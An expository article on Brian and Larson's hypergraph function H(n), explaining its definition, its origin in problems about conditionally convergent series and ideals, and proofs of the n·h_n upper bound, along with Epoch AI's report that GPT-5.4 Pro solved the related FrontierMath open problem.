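# The Ramsey-Style Hypergraph Problem Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro: The Question, the Earlier Bounds and the Proof

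## What did the problem ask?

The Ramsey-style hypergraph problem belongs to extremal combinatorics, which studies how large a finite structure can grow before it must contain a given pattern. A hypergraph is a collection of subsets of a set of points. The problem asks for H(n), the largest number of points a hypergraph can cover if no choice of its subsets covers more than n points exactly once. Will Brian and Paul Larson introduced H(n) in *Choosing Between Incompatible Ideals* (2019), in work that bears on infinite series. They showed that for large n it lies between about 0.72 n ln n and n ln n, and conjectured that the upper bound is correct.

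Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, later contributed the question to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. In March 2026, Epoch AI announced in *First AI solution on FrontierMath* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had solved it. It was the first problem in the collection to be solved by an AI.

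### Partitions and the number H(n)

A *hypergraph* is a set of points, called *vertices*, together with a collection of subsets of those points, called *edges*. Unlike the edges of an ordinary graph, which each join two vertices, the edges of a hypergraph can contain any number of vertices and overlap freely. A vertex that lies in no edge is *isolated*.

For any selection P of the edges, a vertex may lie in none of the selected edges, in exactly one, or in several. Only the vertices in exactly one edge of P matter for the problem, and their number is the *exactly-once count* of P, written u(P).

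Brian and Larson phrase the same idea in terms of partitions, but they use the word in a special sense. An ordinary partition splits a whole set into parts that do not overlap. Here, a hypergraph contains a *partition of size m* if we can choose m of its vertices and some of its edges so that each chosen vertex lies in exactly one chosen edge. The chosen edges split those m vertices into separate parts, but they may overlap at other vertices.

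For a given selection P, the largest possible set of such vertices is the set of all vertices that P covers exactly once. A hypergraph therefore has no partition larger than n exactly when u(P) ≤ n for every selection P. GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer, in the transcript that Epoch AI released, starts from this restatement, which is usually easier to work with.

H(n) is the largest number of vertices in a hypergraph that has no isolated vertices and keeps all its exactly-once counts at or below n. If isolated vertices were allowed, the number of vertices would have no limit, because an isolated vertex never adds to any count. To prove that H(n) is at least some number, it is enough to find one hypergraph with that many vertices that meets both conditions, called a *witness*.

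Large witnesses need overlapping edges. If no two edges meet, selecting all of them covers every vertex exactly once, so the hypergraph can have at most n vertices. No edge can have more than n vertices either, because a single edge is itself a selection and covers each of its vertices exactly once. When edges share vertices, a vertex that counts when one edge is selected alone stops counting when another edge containing it is added. Such a hypergraph is difficult to construct because the overlaps must keep the count to at most n for every selection, and a hypergraph with e edges has 2^e selections.

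### An example with eight vertices

Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, the problem statement for the collection, illustrates the definition with an example from Brian and Larson's paper. It has eight vertices, numbered 1 to 8, and four edges:

A = {1, 3, 4, 5}, B = {2, 3, 4, 5}, C = {4, 5, 6, 7}, D = {4, 5, 6, 8}.

Vertices 4 and 5 lie in all four edges. Vertex 3 lies in A and B, vertex 6 lies in C and D, and each of the other four vertices has one edge to itself. There are 16 selections. The empty one covers nothing, and the other 15 give these counts:

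| Selected edges | Vertices in exactly one of them | Exactly-once count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |
| D | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 4 |
| A, B | 1, 2 | 2 |
| C, D | 7, 8 | 2 |
| A, C | 1, 3, 6, 7 | 4 |
| A, D | 1, 3, 6, 8 | 4 |
| B, C | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4 |
| B, D | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 4 |
| A, B, D | 1, 2, 6, 8 | 4 |
| A, C, D | 1, 3, 7, 8 | 4 |
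| B, C, D | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 4 |
| A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4 |

No count exceeds 4, so the hypergraph shows that H(4) ≥ 8. Under the same limit, edges without overlaps could cover only half as many vertices. The table shows how overlaps keep the count down. Going from A alone to A and C adds vertices 6 and 7 to the count but removes 4 and 5, which both edges contain. Adding B to that pair adds vertex 2 and removes vertex 3. Thirteen of the fifteen selections have a count of exactly 4.

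A smaller case can be checked by hand. Suppose the vertices are a, b and c, and the edges are {a, c} and {b, c}. Each edge alone has a count of 2. Together they cover a and b once and c twice, so the count is again 2. Therefore H(2) ≥ 3.

To see that three is the maximum, suppose a finite hypergraph has four or more vertices, none of them isolated, and no selection of its edges covers more than two vertices exactly once. We can delete edges one at a time for as long as every vertex remains covered. The condition on selections still holds, because any selection from the remaining edges was also a selection from the original ones. When no further deletion is possible, each remaining edge has at least one vertex that no other remaining edge covers. Selecting all the remaining edges covers each of these vertices exactly once, so at most two edges remain. Each has at most two vertices, because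 an edge selected alone covers all its vertices exactly once. Two such edges can cover four vertices only if they are disjoint, but then selecting both covers all four exactly once, which contradicts the assumption. So H(2) = 3.

The same argument works for any n. Deletion leaves at most n edges, each with at most n vertices, so H(n) is at most n². This bound is crude, but it proves that a largest hypergraph exists, which the definition leaves open.

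### Why the problem is "Ramsey-style"

Ramsey theory, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, is the study of how big a structure must be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. In its best-known example, any party of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers, while a party of five may include neither. The hypergraph problem is similar. Any hypergraph with more than H(n) vertices, none of them isolated, must contain a partition larger than n. For example, H(2) = 3, so any such hypergraph with four vertices contains a partition of size 3. A witness corresponds to the party of five because it shows that a hypergraph of its size can still avoid the pattern.

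The resemblance stops there, though because of the name the problem could be confused with hypergraph Ramsey numbers, a different and much older family of quantities that concern colourings. In *New Tower-Type Lower Bounds for Hypergraph Ramsey Numbers*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2026) define r_k(s, m) as the smallest N such that every red-blue colouring of the k-element subsets of N points contains either s points whose k-element subsets are all red or m points whose k-element subsets are all blue. *Two-color Ramsey lower bounds for bounded degree hypergraphs* (2026) treats a variant, r(H), in which the colouring must contain a one-coloured copy of a given hypergraph H. This H is not the function in H(n).

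The definition of H(n) doesn't involve colours, and it allows edges of different sizes. H(n) also stays below n², while classical hypergraph Ramsey numbers can grow like towers of exponentials once k is at least 3, as in the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, where each term is 2 raised to the power of the one before. GPT-5.4 Pro's result has no bearing on the classical numbers.

### How to compare rates of growth

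Brian and Larson's two bounds use different logarithms, which makes it harder to see how close the bounds are. The natural logarithm, ln n, has base e ≈ 2.718, and log₂ n has base 2. The two logarithms differ only by a constant factor, since log₂ n = ln n / ln 2 ≈ 1.443 ln n.

The lower bound is a sequence k_n, which comes from a construction that splits the budget into two nearly equal halves again and again. It starts at k_1 = 1 and continues by the rule

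k_n = ⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The first values are 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 13. For large n the sequence grows like ½ n log₂ n, which is the same as about 0.72 n ln n.

The upper bound is n·h_n, where h_t is the *harmonic number* 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t. Harmonic numbers grow very slowly and stay close to ln t + 0.577, where 0.577… is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. For example, h_20 is about 3.598, and ln 20 + 0.577 is about 3.573. The upper bound is therefore roughly n ln n + 0.577 n. For n = 4, the bound is 4 × 25/12 ≈ 8.33. Since H(4) is a whole number, it is at most 8, so the eight-vertex example is the best possible.

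In an expression such as n ln n + 0.577 n, the part that grows fastest is the *leading term*. As n increases, the rest matters less and less in proportion, though it shrinks slowly: at n = 1,000,000 the second term is still about 4% of the first. The notation o(n log n) stands for any quantity that becomes negligible beside n log n, in the sense that their ratio tends to zero. The base of the logarithm makes no difference there, because changing it only multiplies by a constant. In this notation Brian and Larson's conjecture reads

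H(n) = n ln n + o(n log n).

In other words, H(n) divided by n ln n should tend to 1. Before 2026, the bounds were consistent with any limit from about 0.72 to 1, or with no limit at all.

A statement about leading terms gives little information about any particular small n. For n = 16, n ln n is about 44.4 and k_16 is 48, so H(16) is larger than its conjectured leading term. Finding the value of H(16) or H(20) requires looking at actual hypergraphs.

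### The three versions of the task

H(n) soon becomes very hard to find as n grows. Epoch AI's statement lists the values known when it was written, which are 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 14 and 17 for H(1) to H(7). Lauren Ostrea, an undergraduate, found the last of these in 2022 with a computer program that had to run overnight to rule out 18 vertices. Epoch AI also estimates that a search for a 45-vertex witness with a budget of 15, even if limited to edges of size 14 or 15, would involve about 3.3 × 10^163 candidate hypergraphs. A machine that checked 10^18 of them per second would need on the order of 10^138 years. Checking a single candidate of this size is easy, and this gap between finding and checking made the problem attractive as a test. Epoch AI set it in three versions.

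The warm-up is to find a hypergraph with at least 64 vertices, no isolated vertices, at most 20 edges, and no partition larger than 20. Mathematicians already knew how to build one.

The *single challenge* is the same request with 66 vertices in place of 64. No construction of that size was known, and the upper bound of 71 at n = 20 allowed for one but didn't guarantee that it existed. The target is two above the record so that a trivial tweak to the known example would not be enough. The limit of 20 edges doesn't make the challenge harder, since the deletion argument above reduces any witness with a budget of 20 to at most 20 edges. It also lets a computer check an answer quickly, because 20 edges have only 1,048,576 selections.

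The *full problem* asks for a general method, written as a Python program that takes n as input and outputs a hypergraph that stays within the budget n and has at least c·k_n vertices, for some constant c greater than 1. The improvement may fail for small n, but it must hold at n = 15, where k_15 is 43 and the program therefore has to produce at least 44 vertices. For every n up to 100, the program must finish within 10 minutes on a typical laptop. The constant c must be the same for all larger n, so a method that gains only a few vertices each time fails, because its proportional advantage over k_n shrinks towards zero. Checking every selection is impractical near n = 100, since a hypergraph with 100 edges has about 10^30 of them, so a convincing solution needs a proof that the method always stays within the budget.

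The full problem is the most general of the three versions, but a solution to it need not solve the single challenge. At n = 20 the old bound k_20 is 60, and a constant slightly above 1 would require only 61 vertices, fewer than the warm-up does. The full problem also requires less than Brian and Larson's conjecture. Any c above 1 is enough, whereas the conjecture implies that the ratio of H(n) to k_n approaches 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. But the conjecture concerns only very large n and would not by itself provide a program that works at n = 15.

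According to Epoch AI's record of attempts, an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, failed all three versions of the problem, including the warm-up. GPT-5.4 Pro solved the full problem.

The model's first construction has 44 vertices at n = 15 and exceeds k_n by a fixed factor for all n ≥ 15. Later in the same conversation, the model gave a more general construction that matches the upper bound's leading term, n ln n, and so proves Brian and Larson's conjecture.

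## Why did mathematicians want to know H(n)?

H(n) began as a tool for a problem about infinite series. Brian had studied how many series can all go to infinity under the same choice of terms. He and Larson then generalized this to a question about collections of sets called ideals, and introduced H(n) to find an upper bound on the answer.

### Sending several series to infinity

A series *converges* if its partial sums, the running totals of its terms, approach a finite limit. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to ln 2. It converges only because its terms cancel, since the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. A series is *conditionally convergent* if it converges but would diverge with all its minus signs removed.

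Keeping only some of the terms can change the total completely. A set A of positive whole numbers *sends the series to infinity* if the partial sums of the terms whose positions are in A tend to +∞ or to −∞. In the example, the odd numbers send the series to +∞ and the even numbers send it to −∞. Partial sums that swing up and down forever don't count.

With several series, the same set A has to work for all of them, though it may send some to +∞ and others to −∞. The definition has to allow both directions because any set that sends a series to +∞ sends its negative to −∞.

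*Three conditionally convergent series* (Brian, 2018) gives a short proof that a suitable set always exists for two series. The proof sorts the positions into four groups by the signs of the two terms at each position. Either one of these groups or the union of two of them sends both series to infinity.

The same method can fail for three series, as Brian shows with this example:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
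|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | −1/6 | 1/7 | −1/8 |
| Series 2 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | −1/7 | 0 |
| Series 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/8 |

The signs repeat every four positions, so the terms form four groups, one for each remainder when the position is divided by 4. A union of these groups sends series 2 to infinity only if it includes exactly one of remainders 1 and 3, because the terms cancel if it includes both. Likewise, it sends series 3 to infinity only if it includes exactly one of remainders 2 and 0. A union that meets both conditions leaves series 1 with one group of positive terms and one group of negative terms, which cancel, so series 1 converges.

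Taking only part of a group solves the problem. Let A contain every number with remainder 1 (1, 5, 9, …) and every second number with remainder 2 (2, 10, 18, …). In series 2 and series 3, the nonzero terms with indices in A are all positive and add up to infinity. In series 1, the positive and negative terms with indices in A both have infinite sums, but the positive terms are about twice as dense, so this series also goes to +∞. Brian's main theorem is that for any three conditionally convergent series, there is a single set that sends all three to infinity.

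### Four series that no set can send together

The theorem doesn't extend to four series. Fedor Nazarov found a counterexample in reply to a question that Brian had posted on the online forum MathOverflow. It divides the positive whole numbers into consecutive blocks of even length. Block m has length b_m, and each block is at least (m − 1)³ times as long as all the earlier blocks together. Within a block, the terms of each series all have the same size and their signs alternate. The table gives the first term of block m, and 0 means that the whole block is zero:

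| | First term, m odd | First term, m even |
|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 1/m | 1/m |
| Series 2 | 1/m | −1/m |
| Series 3 | 1/b_m | 0 |
| Series 4 | 0 | 1/b_m |

Suppose A sends series 3 to +∞. Then in infinitely many odd-numbered blocks, A must contain more odd numbers than even ones, by a margin of more than b_m/m². Otherwise each late block would add at most 1/m² to series 3, and the total would stay finite. The terms of series 1 and series 2 have size 1/m, so the same margin adds more than b_m/m³ to each. Because the blocks grow so fast, this eventually outweighs all the earlier terms. Therefore the partial sums of series 1 and series 2 are both positive at the end of infinitely many odd-numbered blocks.

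If A also sends series 4 to +∞, the same reasoning applies to the even-numbered blocks. Series 1 and series 2 have opposite signs in those blocks, so the partial sums of series 2 are negative infinitely often. They are also positive infinitely often, so series 2 tends to neither +∞ nor −∞. For the other combinations of directions, a similar argument rules out either series 1 or series 2.

The number four surprised Brian, who had expected an uncountable infinity, larger than the infinity of the whole numbers. The question of how many series it takes before no single set makes them all tend to infinity came from work in set theory on the sizes of infinite collections. An uncountable infinity is the correct answer to a similar question about reordering the terms instead of dropping some, because for any countable list of conditionally convergent series, a single reordering makes every one of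 them tend to +∞ or −∞.

### How many series guarantee n?

Since one set can't always send every series to infinity, the next question is how many a well-chosen set can always send. Let ß(n) be the smallest number k such that, for any k conditionally convergent series, some set sends at least n of them to infinity. Brian's theorem gives ß(3) = 3, and Nazarov's example gives ß(4) ≥ 5.

By extending Nazarov's idea, Brian and Larson constructed 2n series of which no set can send more than n + 2 to infinity. The series form n pairs. If a set sends both series of a pair to infinity, the first of them must go in the opposite direction to the first series of every other pair that the set sends to infinity. There are only two directions, so this can happen for at most two pairs, and each of the others contributes at most one series. It follows that ß(n + 3) is at least 2n + 1, or equivalently

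ß(n) ≥ 2n − 5.

The bound ß(n) ≥ 2n − 5 improves on the obvious bound ß(n) ≥ n only from n = 6 onwards. In their 2019 preprint, Brian and Larson mistakenly state that Nazarov's example proves ß(3) ≥ 4, which would contradict Brian's theorem. The 2021 journal version has the correct ß(4) ≥ 5. The bound 2n − 5 is the same in both versions.

None of this shows that ß(n) is finite for every n. Brian and Larson moved to a more general setting to prove that it is.

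### Choosing between ideals

An *ideal* on an infinite set X is a collection of subsets of X that contains every finite subset, every subset of each of its members, and the union of any two of its members. Its members are the subsets that count as small. An ideal is *proper* if X is not in it. Two proper ideals are *incompatible* if X is the union of a member of one and a member of the other. A set *chooses between* two incompatible ideals if it belongs to exactly one of them.

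Every conditionally convergent series gives such a pair. The first ideal consists of all sets A for which the positive terms in A have a finite total. The second consists of all sets A for which the negative terms in A have a finite total. For 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, the even numbers are in the first ideal and the odd numbers are in the second. Together they make up all the positive whole numbers, so the two ideals are incompatible. Here is how several sets behave:

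| Set A | In the first ideal? | In the second ideal? | Chooses? | Kept terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | no | yes | yes | tend to +∞ |
| Even numbers | yes | no | yes | tend to −∞ |
| Square numbers | yes | yes | no | converge |
| All numbers | no | no | no | converge |
| Odd numbers and multiples of 4 | no | no | no | tend to +∞ |

A set that chooses between the two ideals always makes the series diverge to infinity, because the terms of one sign have an infinite total and those of the other sign have a finite one. The converse is false. In the last row, both totals are infinite, but the series still diverges to infinity because the positive terms outweigh the negative ones.

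I(n) is the smallest number k such that, for any k pairs of incompatible ideals on any set, some subset chooses between at least n of the pairs. Choosing is at least as demanding as sending to infinity, so ß(n) ≤ I(n).

The two numbers can differ, since ß(3) = 3 but I(3) = 4. Brian's three series above show why three pairs of ideals are too few. A set that chooses for series 2 keeps an infinite total from the odd positions, where series 1 is positive. A set that chooses for series 3 keeps an infinite total from the even positions, where series 1 is negative. A set that does both can't choose for series 1, although it may send that series to infinity.

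Series and ideals also differ for infinite collections. Brian and Larson prove that for any infinite collection of conditionally convergent series, one set sends infinitely many of them to infinity. They show that the corresponding statement for ideals is false by giving an infinite sequence of incompatible pairs for which every set chooses between only finitely many.

### From ideals to hypergraphs

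The definition of I(n) refers to arbitrary infinite sets, but Brian and Larson reduce it to a finite problem. Their reduction starts with k pairs of incompatible ideals on a set X. A subset of X is *tame* if it belongs to at least one ideal in every pair. A tame set gets the label + for each pair where it belongs only to the second ideal, − where it belongs only to the first, and no label where it belongs to both. For series, the labels give the direction in which the set sends the series. The labels form a *partial function* with two values, + and −, because some pairs may have no label.

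In Brian's example, the four groups of positions are tame and have these labels:

| Remainder on division by 4 | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | none |
| 2 | − | none | + |
| 3 | + | − | none |
| 0 | − | none | − |

Brian and Larson show that the tame sets provide both labels for every pair, so each column contains both. They call this property *full*. Because the ideals in each pair are incompatible, we can divide X into two parts, one from each ideal. The k divisions cut X into at most 2^k pieces. Each piece is tame because it lies inside one part of every division. For any pair, the part from the second ideal is not in the first ideal, since otherwise X would be too. This part is a union of finitely many pieces, so at least one of them is also outside the first ideal, and that piece has the label +. The same argument with the other part gives a piece with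 the label −.

The next step is to combine tame sets. Suppose at least one of several tame sets has a label for a certain pair, and no two have opposite labels for it. Then all of them belong to the same ideal of the pair, and so does their union. At least one of them is outside the other ideal, so the union is too. The union therefore chooses between the two ideals. To choose between many pairs at once, it is enough to select partial functions that agree on many pairs.

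Conversely, every full family of partial functions comes from some collection of incompatible ideals. So I(n) is the smallest k such that every full family on k pairs contains a selection that labels at least n pairs without conflict. For each k there are only finitely many such families.

Hypergraphs enter when we ignore the labels. The *domain* of a partial function is the set of pairs to which it gives a label. Take the k pairs as vertices and the domains as edges. No vertex is isolated, because the family is full. If k is greater than H(n), this hypergraph must contain a partition of size at least n + 1. For each selected edge, choose one function with that domain. Each of the n + 1 vertices lies in only one selected edge, so only one of the chosen functions labels it and there can be no conflict. Therefore

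I(n + 1) ≤ H(n) + 1.

In Brian's example, the domains are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. These are the edges of the three-vertex witness for H(2) ≥ 3 from the previous section, and series 1 is the vertex they share.

Ignoring the labels loses information, so I(n + 1) could be smaller than H(n) + 1. If two selected functions give the same label to a pair, the union of their sets still chooses between the pair's ideals. But in the hypergraph, the corresponding vertex lies in two selected edges, so it doesn't count.

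### What a bound on H(n) implies

The three quantities form a chain:

ß(n + 1) ≤ I(n + 1) ≤ H(n) + 1.

Adding 1 to an upper bound on H(n) gives an upper bound on both I(n) and ß(n). For example, H(20) ≤ 71 implies that among any 72 conditionally convergent series, there are at least 21 that a single set sends to infinity. The bound H(n) ≤ n·h_n, proved in the next section, shows that I(n) and ß(n) are finite and grow no faster than about n ln n.

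Lower bounds don't carry over in the same way, because a larger witness raises the lower bound on H(n), but I(n + 1) and ß(n + 1) may still be much smaller. A lower bound on I(n + 1) requires a full family of partial functions in which every selection labels at most n pairs without conflict. This is harder than keeping the exactly-once count small, because pairs on which several functions agree also count. There are only two labels, so among any three functions defined on the same pair, at least two agree there. Brian and Larson's tree construction, the source of the numbers k_n, has suitable labels, so it also proves I(n + 1) ≥ k_n + 1.

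For small n, these bounds give the following values:

| n | Lower bound, k_(n−1) + 1 | I(n) | Upper bound, H(n−1) + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 or 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 17 | 17 or 18 | 18 |

I(1) is 1. Brian and Larson did not settle whether I(7) is 14 or 15, either in 2019 or in the journal version. If it is 14, then I(n + 1) can be smaller than H(n) + 1. If it is 15, the lower bound from k_n is not always exact. They suspected that both happen for some n. The table's row for n = 8 uses Ostrea's later result, H(7) = 17. For series, the table and Nazarov's example together show that ß(4) is 5 or 6.

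The transcript released by Epoch AI shows that GPT-5.4 Pro constructed hypergraphs without labels, so its construction doesn't improve the lower bound on I(n) or ß(n). *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a computer-checked version of the proof, also covers only H(n). Epoch AI says Brian's planned paper may include further work based on the model's ideas, but no published result appears to extend the construction to I(n). The known lower and upper bounds on I(n) therefore still have leading terms of about 0.72 n ln n and n ln n. The gap is wider for ß(n), whose lower bound grows only in proportion to n.

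Before 2026, a better upper bound on H(n) might have lowered the leading term of the upper bounds on I(n) and ß(n). Now that H(n) is known to grow like n ln n, any such improvement will have to use the labels or the series themselves.

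## Why can H(n) not exceed about n ln n?

In a hypergraph that respects the budget n, at most n vertices lie in exactly one edge of any selection of edges. Applying this limit to a few selections is enough to prove that H(n) is finite. Brian and Larson get the sharper bound n·h_n by taking a weighted average over all selections. A shorter proof from 2024 gives the same bound, and a small change to it also shows that the published value of H(7) is wrong.

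### Why H(n) is finite

Brian and Larson call a hypergraph *economical* if it has no isolated vertices but deleting any edge would create at least one. Each edge of an economical hypergraph therefore has at least one *private vertex*, which lies in no other edge.

Any finite hypergraph without isolated vertices can be made economical by deleting unneeded edges one at a time, as in the proof that H(2) = 3. The hypergraph stays within its budget, so only economical hypergraphs need to be considered to find H(n).

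Selecting all the edges shows that there are at most n of them, and selecting one alone shows that it has at most n vertices. As before, this gives

H(n) ≤ n².

This argument assumes that the hypergraph is finite, but an infinite one also has a selection of edges that covers more than n vertices exactly once. To find one, we pick n² + 1 of its vertices and cut every edge down to the part that lies among them. This gives a finite hypergraph with more than n² vertices, none of them isolated, so some selection of the shortened edges covers more than n vertices exactly once. Replacing each selected edge with an original edge it came from gives a selection in the infinite hypergraph that covers those vertices exactly once too. Brian and Larson mention that two standard theorems about families of sets, the sunflower lemma and the Sauer–Shelah lemma, would also prove that H(n) is finite.

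For n = 20 the bound is 400, which is far too high. To cover almost n² vertices, n edges of size n would have to be nearly disjoint, and then selecting all of them would cover almost n² vertices exactly once. The proof doesn't account for this because it uses only selections of one edge or all edges, and treats the two cases separately.

### Averaging over selections of every size

Brian and Larson sort the vertices by *degree*, the number of edges that contain them. An economical hypergraph with budget n has at most n edges. If it has fewer, they add empty edges until there are exactly n. An empty edge covers nothing, so it doesn't affect any count.

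Let d_k be the number of vertices of degree k. No vertex is isolated and there are only n edges, so every degree is between 1 and n. The number of vertices is therefore d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n.

Now fix a number j from 0 to n − 1 and consider every selection that leaves out exactly j of the n edges. There are C(n, j) of them, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. A vertex of degree k counts in such a selection if exactly one of its k edges remains, which means that the other k − 1 are among the j edges left out. There are k ways to choose the edge that remains. The other j − k + 1 omitted edges must come from the n − k edges that don't contain the vertex. So the vertex counts in

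k · C(n−k, j−k+1)

of the selections. If k is greater than j + 1, this number is zero, because leaving out j edges can't remove all but one of the edges at the vertex.

Adding up the exactly-once counts of all C(n, j) selections gives the sum of these numbers over all vertices. Each count is at most n, so the total is at most n · C(n, j). The result is one inequality for each j:

d_1 · C(n−1, j) + 2d_2 · C(n−2, j−1) + … + (j+1)d_(j+1) · C(n−j−1, 0) ≤ n · C(n, j).

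For j = 0 the inequality is d_1 ≤ n. For j = n − 1 the selections are the single edges, and the inequality limits the sum of the edge sizes to n². The inequalities for j between 0 and n − 1 give information that the n² bound does not.

### The weights for n = 4

With a budget of 4 there are four inequalities. The last column gives the weight by which Brian and Larson multiply each of them, 1 / C(3, j):

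| Edges left out | Number of selections | Inequality | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | d_1 ≤ 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3d_1 + 2d_2 ≤ 16 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3d_1 + 4d_2 + 3d_3 ≤ 24 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | d_1 + 2d_2 + 3d_3 + 4d_4 ≤ 16 | 1 |

None of the inequalities treats all vertices equally. In the second, for example, a vertex of degree 1 contributes 3, a vertex of degree 2 contributes 2, and vertices of higher degree contribute nothing. The weights even this out. After multiplication, the contributions of a degree-1 vertex to the four inequalities are 1, 1, 1 and 1. For degree 2 they are 0, 2/3, 4/3 and 2, for degree 3 they are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and for degree 4 they are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The total is 4 in every case. Adding the weighted inequalities therefore gives

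4(d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4) ≤ 4 + 16/3 + 8 + 16 = 100/3.

Dividing by 4 shows that there are at most 25/3 ≈ 8.33 vertices, which is 4·h_4.

The eight-vertex hypergraph from the first section comes close to this limit. Vertices 1, 2, 7 and 8 have degree 1, vertices 3 and 6 have degree 2, and vertices 4 and 5 have degree 4, so d_1 = 4, d_2 = 2, d_3 = 0 and d_4 = 2. Three of the inequalities hold with equality. In the other, for selections that leave out two edges, the left side is 20 and the limit is 24. The difference of 4 arises because the selections {A, B} and {C, D} each have a count of 2, when 4 is allowed. Multiplying this difference by the weight 1/3 and dividing by 4 gives the 1/3 of a vertex that separates 8 from 8⅓.

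### The same weights for every n

For general n, the weight of the inequality for j is 1 / C(n−1, j). These weights are the reciprocals of a row of Pascal's triangle, and again they give vertices of every degree the same total. To prove this, add up the weighted contributions of a vertex of degree k. Each is k times the fraction C(n−k, j−k+1) / C(n−1, j), which we can rewrite using

C(n−1, j) · C(j, k−1) = C(n−1, k−1) · C(n−k, j−k+1).

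Both sides count the ways to choose j people from n − 1 and then k − 1 leaders from among those j. The left side chooses the j people first, and the right side chooses the leaders first. It follows that the fraction equals C(j, k−1) / C(n−1, k−1). Now j appears only in the numerator, and the *hockey-stick identity* gives the sum of the numerators:

C(k−1, k−1) + C(k, k−1) + … + C(n−1, k−1) = C(n, k).

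For example, C(2, 2) + C(3, 2) + C(4, 2) = 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 = C(5, 3). By this identity, the total for the vertex is k · C(n, k) / C(n−1, k−1), which equals n for every k.

On the right side, the weighted limit for j is n · C(n, j) / C(n−1, j) = n · n/(n−j). As j runs from 0 to n − 1, the denominator n − j runs through all the whole numbers from n down to 1, so these limits add up to n²·h_n. The combined inequality says that n times the number of vertices is at most n²·h_n. Dividing by n gives

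H(n) ≤ n·h_n = n + n/2 + n/3 + … + n/n.

Since h_n is less than ln n + 0.5773 + 1/(2n), H(n) is less than about n ln n + 0.577n + ½. The last two terms matter for small n. At n = 4, n ln n is about 5.5, while the full expression is about 8.35.

### What equality would require

Every weight is positive, so H(n) could equal n·h_n only if all n inequalities held with equality. The inequality for j = 0 would then give d_1 = n, and substituting each result into the next inequality would give d_2 = n/2, d_3 = n/3, and so on. A hypergraph that reached the bound would therefore have exactly n/k vertices of each degree k. Every selection would also have a count of exactly n, because the average count can equal n only if every count does.

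For n = 2, this means two vertices of degree 1 and one of degree 2, as in the hypergraph with edges {a, c} and {b, c}. Equality is impossible for n ≥ 3 because n/(n−1) is not a whole number.

The numbers n/k satisfy all the inequalities, even when they are fractions, so no other choice of weights could give a smaller bound from these inequalities alone. Proving a smaller bound requires another fact, such as that the number of vertices of each degree is a whole number.

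In this ideal profile, a range of high degrees can contribute as many vertices as a range of low ones. If n is at least 2,000, the degrees from 101 to 200 account for about 0.69n vertices, and so do the degrees from 1,001 to 2,000. For n = 4, the profile has 4, 2, 4/3 and 1 vertices of degrees 1, 2, 3 and 4. The eight-vertex example follows this only roughly, since it has no vertices of degree 3 and two of degree 4.

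### Deleting one edge at a time

The same bound has a shorter proof, which comes from work on a different problem. A company placing wireless base stations wants to maximise the number of clients covered by exactly one station, because a client within range of two gets bad service from interference. Cervenjak, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Unique Coverage on Streams*, prove that from any ℓ sets one can select some so that at least 1/h_ℓ of the points in the union of all ℓ sets lie in exactly one selected set. An earlier result by Demaine and colleagues had 10.66 ln(ℓ + 1) in place of h_ℓ.

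For hypergraphs with budget n, the argument runs as follows. Start with all ℓ edges of an economical hypergraph. At most n vertices lie in exactly one edge, so some edge has at most n/ℓ private vertices. Delete that edge. Only its private vertices become uncovered, because every other vertex in it also lies in a remaining edge. Among the ℓ − 1 edges that are left, some edge now has at most n/(ℓ−1) private vertices, and deleting it uncovers no more than that. Continue until no edges are left. The last deletion uncovers at most n vertices. By then every vertex has become uncovered, so the number of vertices is at most

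n/ℓ + n/(ℓ−1) + … + n/2 + n = n·h_ℓ.

An economical hypergraph has at most n edges, so this is at most n·h_n.

In the eight-vertex example, we can delete A first, which uncovers only vertex 1. Deleting C then uncovers vertex 7. The remaining edges, B and D, each have two private vertices, so deleting B uncovers two vertices, and deleting D uncovers the last four. The losses are 1, 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 8.

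This proof also explains Brian and Larson's weights. Suppose that there are n edges, counting any dummies, and that we delete them in random order instead of always choosing the edge with the fewest private vertices. When i edges remain, they are equally likely to be any of the C(n, i) selections of that size. The next deletion uncovers each vertex that lies in exactly one of them with probability 1/i. The average number of vertices lost at this step is therefore the average exactly-once count of the selections with i edges, divided by i. Every vertex is lost exactly once, so these averages must add up to the total number of vertices:

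number of vertices = sum over i of (average count for i edges) / i.

Each average is at most n, so the sum is again at most n·h_n. A single selection of i edges has weight 1 / (i · C(n, i)) in this sum, which equals 1 / (n · C(n−1, i−1)). If the selection leaves out j edges, then i = n − j and C(n−1, i−1) = C(n−1, j), so this is Brian and Larson's weight apart from the constant factor n. For the eight-vertex example, the average counts for four, three, two and one edges are 4, 4, 10/3 and 4, and the sum is 1 + 4/3 + 5/3 + 4 = 8.

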